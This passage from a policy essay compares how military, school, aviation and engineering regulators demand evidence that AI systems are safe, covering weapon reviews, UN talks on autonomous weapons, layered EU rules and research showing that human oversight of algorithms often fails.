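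The Pentagon is also trying to approve some systems faster. Under a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Soldiers can die waiting for a defence, so it is right to consider the risk of delay. However, if officials have to explain only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

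### Law, training and measured trust

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them. AI is harder to review than an artillery shell because lawyers need to know how the system will behave in places where nobody has tested it, and an update can change that behavior.

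Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers the targeting software that falls outside the American senior review. It requires teams to identify ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that they do. As in the United States, the defence ministry judges its own systems.

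Few of these rules deal with what operators will do when the AI is wrong. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2025 draft from a UN group of experts that calls for measures to detect and correct that bias. Neither text sets a test that training has to pass, so an army could satisfy both with minimal training.

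In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation as part of its work for the US defence department. The centre develops ways to assess whether operators trust an autonomous system about as much as its performance warrants. Its guidebook on testing autonomous weapons covers both the system's reliability and the operator's trust. Both need to be measured, because neither a reliability score nor a trust questionnaire is enough on its own to show a mismatch between them.

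Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

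In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on ones that directly target people. An unpredictable weapon could not meet any sensible demand for evidence. A ban on targeting people would apply however well the weapon worked, as the EU's ban on reading pupils' emotions does for its systems. For now, the talks do not require anyone to produce evidence of either kind.

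### One standard or several

| Setting | Who gives evidence to whom | Before use | After use | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in EU schools, from December 2027 | Provider keeps it for the authorities | Provider's own assessment | Monitoring and incident reports | The person overseeing it, the provider or an authority |
| AI for pupils in England | Supplier to school | Safety tests of each version | Usage reports to teachers | Teachers and administrators |
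| Aircraft software | Manufacturer to aviation authority | Official approval | Fault reports | The authority, and sometimes the pilot |
| Building design in the US | Engineer to client and building authority | Sealed drawings | Usually nothing until damage appears | The engineer or the authority |
| Autonomous weapons in the US | Developers and testers to senior officials | Two approvals, with exceptions | Monitoring and new tests after changes | Operators and commanders |

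Each sector needs its own standard, because a single certificate of trustworthiness would hide differences in the harm that faults cause and in the tests that are useful. A regulator can let a school discover some faults in use, because a teacher can correct a bad hint the next day, but nobody can undo a military strike. A school needs to test a system in a trial with pupils, an engineering firm needs to test it on calculations with known answers, and an army needs to test it against an opponent who is trying to fool it.

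Separate standards also let the public decide some questions on grounds other than accuracy. The EU bans emotion recognition in schools but could allow similar technology in cars to detect sleepy drivers. It could not make that distinction with a single error limit for all sectors.

One argument for common standards is that a model used in several sectors may make the same error in all of them, such as misreading units, while each regulator sees only its own sector's complaints. Existing rules also leave gaps. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so military planning software could fall outside both. General office products raise a similar problem in schools. Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) records a question in April about whether schools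 and parents consented to the AI features in Google's classroom software, which a minister answered by citing the English product standards.

Common tests would also save money. Suppose it costs 3 million to test a model's security and basic skills, and 0.5 million to test one particular use. If twenty customers each ran both sets of tests, they would spend 70 million in total. If the developer ran the general tests once and shared the results, the total would be 13 million. The risk is that all twenty customers would depend on the same general tests, so a fault missed there would affect all of them.

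Layered schemes try to get both advantages by regulating first the model and then the product built on it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. The high-risk duties then apply to the finished product. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves rule-making to existing regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. An army that uses a model also on general sale can benefit from the duties on the model's developer, although the Act does not govern the army's use of it.

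Some requirements in the English school standards apply further up the supply chain, but the company that deals with the school must make sure that somebody has met them. In the United States, the White House memorandum calls for rules on national security AI to be as consistent as appropriate with those for civilian agencies. The Pentagon's memo on drone defences forbids the services from repeating a safety review of a system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. Limiting the ban to the same use is sensible, because p depends on the use.

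The layers work only if the right information passes between them. An engineering firm needs to know when the developer changes the model, which kinds of error testers found, and what they did not test. The developer needs to hear about errors that appear only on real projects. Rules on updating models may be impossible to standardise, because English schools are supposed to get fixes promptly, while the American military wants no material change without its approval. A developer may therefore have to maintain two versions of the same model and keep separate evidence for each.

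Amugongo and colleagues see trust as a moral relationship and object to any standard that treats trustworthiness as a property an auditor can certify. An explanation tool can satisfy a regulator even if its explanations mean nothing to the pupils whose marks it explains, and an organisation can use a list of principles to look ethical without changing what it does. The Nimrod review supports the second point, since there was a thick file of evidence in that case too. A regulator could meet part of the objection by requiring providers to test their explanations on the people who will receive them.

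### When nobody can check

Nearly all of these rules rely on human oversight. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop it. The Pentagon requires human judgement over the use of force and human approval of critical code. The objection to these rules is that they assume the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

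Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile only if the engineer catches enough errors. In the earlier structural example, an unchecked answer cost 100 on average and a check cost 10, so an engineer who catches only 10% of errors saves exactly as much as the check costs. If she catches fewer, requiring the check makes matters worse, and the harm is greater still if others take her signature as a reason to stop worrying.

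In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Worse, the promise of oversight can help an agency justify a flawed algorithm and shift blame to the person overseeing it. Participants in Kneer and Loi's study blamed supervisors more when the supervised agent was an AI.

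A person who does not catch an AI's errors can still be useful. She can ask a client what a room is for, hear a pupil's appeal, or refuse an unlawful order. If she can be held accountable, she also has reason to insist on a better system. These are reasons to keep a person involved, but a regulator should not count them as a check on the AI's accuracy.

Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. A small test can be enough. An examiner could plant 29 wrong recommendations among ordinary cases, and if the operator rejected all of them, the result would show with 95% confidence that she follows fewer than one in ten. A test that allowed her one mistake would need 46 planted errors. The errors would have to resemble those the system makes in use, and she should meet them during a normal shift, since people check more carefully when they know they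 are being tested.
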